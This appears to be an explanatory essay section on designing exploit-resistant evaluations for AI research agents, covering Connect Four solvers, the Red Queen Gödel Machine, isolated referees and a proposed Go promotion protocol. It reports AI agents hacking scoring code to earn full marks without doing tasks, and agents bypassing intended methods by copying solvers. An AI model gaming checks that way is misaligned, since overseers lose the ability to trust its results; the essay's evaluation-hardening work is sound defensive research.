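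In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The player who moves first can force a win. Suppose a candidate plays 100 games, moving first in half of them, against a deterministic solver, which always gives the same reply in the same position. A perfect candidate would win the 50 games in which it moves first and lose the other 50.

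Suppose the candidate contains only one winning sequence of moves. The sequence has at most 21 moves, because the board has 42 spaces, and it works every time because the solver's replies never change. This candidate also wins 50 games and loses 50, so we can't tell it from a perfect player by the match result.

In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) wrote a Connect Four program with a language model's help. It always moved first and won every game against three other programs. Their program and two of the opponents were deterministic, so a rematch "simply repeated the same game". The perfect record therefore rests on one game against each of those two and ten against the third. Berzack and Katz also used software that checks every possible continuation to prove that their program wins from six fixed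 openings, but they acknowledge that it can lose from others.

Random openings remove most of the value of a memorised line. Eight random moves can produce about 5.8 million sequences in Connect Four. Some of the resulting positions are already lost, so the evaluator should compare the candidate's result *s* with the result *v* that perfect play would achieve from the same position:

shortfall = v − s

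Against a perfect solver the average shortfall cannot be negative, and a player that never spoils a won or drawn position has a shortfall of zero. A test with a short list of openings is easier to game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a platform on which language models play each other, includes a version of its chess test with 20 popular openings. These add variety for models that haven't been prepared for them, but a research agent could prepare for all 20.

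The solver should also choose at random among equally good moves, which doesn't weaken its play. If it has two such moves at each of ten turns, a candidate that relies on memory needs answers to 1,024 sequences instead of one.

With these changes, a solver blocks almost all exploits. An agent can still bypass the intended method by submitting a copy of the solver, and most interesting games have no solver. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of ten games, of which only checkers and Connect Four count as fully solved. Nobody has solved Go on the full board, but exact solvers can handle some Go endgames, so they could check that part of a candidate's play.

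### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

If every fixed test eventually stops being useful, the evaluator could improve along with the agent. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built such a system for coding, paper writing and mathematical proofs. Its AI agents repeatedly edit their own code, and some of them evaluate the others' work.

The search runs in periods called epochs. Within an epoch the evaluators stay frozen, so all candidates face the same standard. At the end, new evaluators compete with the current one on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have already graded. The evaluator with the best cautious estimate of accuracy takes over, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one. If each estimate is within η of the true accuracy Q, then

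Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

so a replacement cannot be much worse on the anchor than the evaluator it replaces.

On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. Judging from the published percentages, there were probably about 112 attempts. If so, the gap is about eight attempts and could be due to chance. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed version at a similar search cost, although one of the reviewers came from the same system. The best proof writer had the highest average grade but earned full marks less often than a hand-designed pipeline (48.3% against 55.0%).

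A moving test makes progress hard to compare, since a rising score may only mean that the test got easier. Iacob and colleagues raise this objection in a blog post on the project and answer it with the anchor. This works for the evaluators and for coding agents, which have a fixed standard. Because paper and proof writers have no such standard, the researchers can compare them across epochs only by sending their work to outside judges afterwards.

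The anchor also limits the system to selecting for what the known examples measure. In Go, the evaluator would be the pool of opponents, but it's less clear what the anchor should be. A set of games against KataGo would bring back the original problem of relying on a fixed opponent. Solved endgames would be safer but cover only part of the game.

Two features carry over well. A loop should change its opponents only at set times, and it should replay the current champion against the new ones instead of keeping the old score. Spacing the changes further and further apart limits the re-scoring, which takes at most about twice the search's evaluation budget if each gap is twice as long as the last. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, which announced the work, describes it as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to learn how far it scales.

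### Keeping the match honest

Better opponents don't help if the agent can change the result. In AutoGo, Claude works in an environment that sends jobs to every worker machine and, as Jang explains, shares a drive with one of them. It is safer to run a referee program on its own machine, which the agent cannot reach. The referee keeps the board and the clock and accepts only moves from the players. The players run in separate processes without internet access, so that neither can slow the other down or consult another program.

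Game Arena has several of these features. Its software checks every chess move, and a model that gives four illegal answers in a row loses. Each pair of models plays 20 games with each colour. In poker, each set of deals is played twice with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck.

Plomecka and colleagues cut the number of games in such tests by 61.7% by playing fewer games between models whose order was already clear. They judged whether the order was clear using ratings that represent each player's strength as a single number, so their method could stop early on a pairing that belongs to a cycle. A research loop should therefore play the full number of games in matches that decide promotion.

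Separation alone may leave faults in the scoring code. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 computer tasks for AI agents and found successful hacks on 22% (*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*). To automate the repairs, they moved the scoring program to an isolated machine that receives only the required files, and had one AI agent look for ways to earn full marks without doing the task while another repaired each fault. A repair counted only if known honest solutions still passed and a fresh agent could still solve the task.

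GPT-5.6 Luna made the repairs, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 tested them on 102 tasks. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded.

| What the attacker had | Originally | After isolation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The scoring code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

After the repairs, honest attempts succeeded almost as often as before (91.2%, down from 93.1%). The repairs helped a great deal, but an attacker that could read the scoring code still succeeded in most attempts. That code is therefore worth hiding from the agent, though a loop shouldn't depend on secrecy alone. A Go referee should be easier to secure than most of these tasks, because it accepts one of 362 moves instead of a folder of files.

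None of this stops an agent from bypassing the intended method. To verify that a program learned Go from scratch, the evaluator has to repeat the training from the submitted code, on a machine with no access to KataGo's networks or games. A quicker check is to replace the trained network with a random one. If the program plays just as well, as the first Gomoku program would have, its strength doesn't come from learning.

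### A protocol for a Go research loop

These tests can be combined for a loop like AutoGo, though nobody has yet tried the whole combination. The proposal below assumes the current champion is about as strong as KataGo at 4,096 visits.

During development, the agent may play a public copy of KataGo any number of times, but those games never decide a promotion. When the agent submits a candidate, the referee runs the following tests.

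| Test | Opponent | Games | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion match | KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai | 400 against each | Beat the champion's average by 5.3 points, and by 4.1 without the best pairing |
| Weak opponent | A conventional amateur-level program | 100 | Win at least 95 |
| Deep search | KataGo at 65,536 visits | 50 | Inspect the games if it wins 10 or more |
| Attack | An adversary trained for 20 GPU-days | 400 | Report the adversary's win rate |
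| Hidden match | A program the agent has never met | 400, once per major release | Researchers judge the result |

In the promotion match, KataGo plays at 4,096 visits. The referee sets the other programs' visits in advance so that the champion wins between 30% and 70% of games, which leaves room for a candidate to score higher. The candidate and the champion each get KataGo's average time per move on identical hardware. The champion replays its matches too, because its old score was probably a little lucky.

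Each match uses 200 new openings, played once with each colour. Every game is played to the end under Tromp-Taylor rules, with the same compensation for White. AutoGo's public site removes dead stones before scoring, which requires a judgement that a scoring program can get wrong. A game that reaches the move limit counts as a loss for the candidate or champion, so neither gains by stalling. If an opponent crashes, the game is replayed.

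The pass mark of 5.3 points is three standard errors of the average difference across four opponents. A candidate no better than the champion would exceed it about once in 740 attempts, so 100 such candidates would produce at least one false promotion about 13% of the time. Leaving out the best pairing guards against a candidate that improved only against KataGo. However, a candidate with a true gain of 5.3 points passes at most about half the time, so the agent should combine several small improvements before submitting them.

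The promotion match takes 3,200 games. If the other opponents need as much time as KataGo, the match will take about 13 days on one good consumer machine, or one day on 13. The deep-search test adds about two days of KataGo's time. An ordinary player that is even with KataGo at 4,096 visits should win at most about 3% of the deep-search games, whereas three of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries still won between 27% and 56%.

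Every few months, the researchers replace some of the opponents and test the champion and a few earlier champions again, this time against the new pool. One KataGo release stays in the pool permanently. Plomecka and colleagues similarly use unchanged models to keep their rating scale steady when new models join.

The protocol would still miss some failures. A strong candidate that also used ring attacks could gain against all four opponents and beat the amateur program. It might look like a real improvement unless someone studied the games or it failed the deep-search test. An attack that fades when KataGo searches more would pass that test. Also, 20 GPU-days of training may be too little to find a candidate's own weaknesses.

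A slightly improved copy of KataGo would pass every match, so only repeating the training would reveal where its strength came from. Repeating it could double the compute used by a project like AutoGo, so researchers would probably do it only for important claims. The protocol would also reject a weak program that contained a valuable discovery, because every rule depends on winning games.
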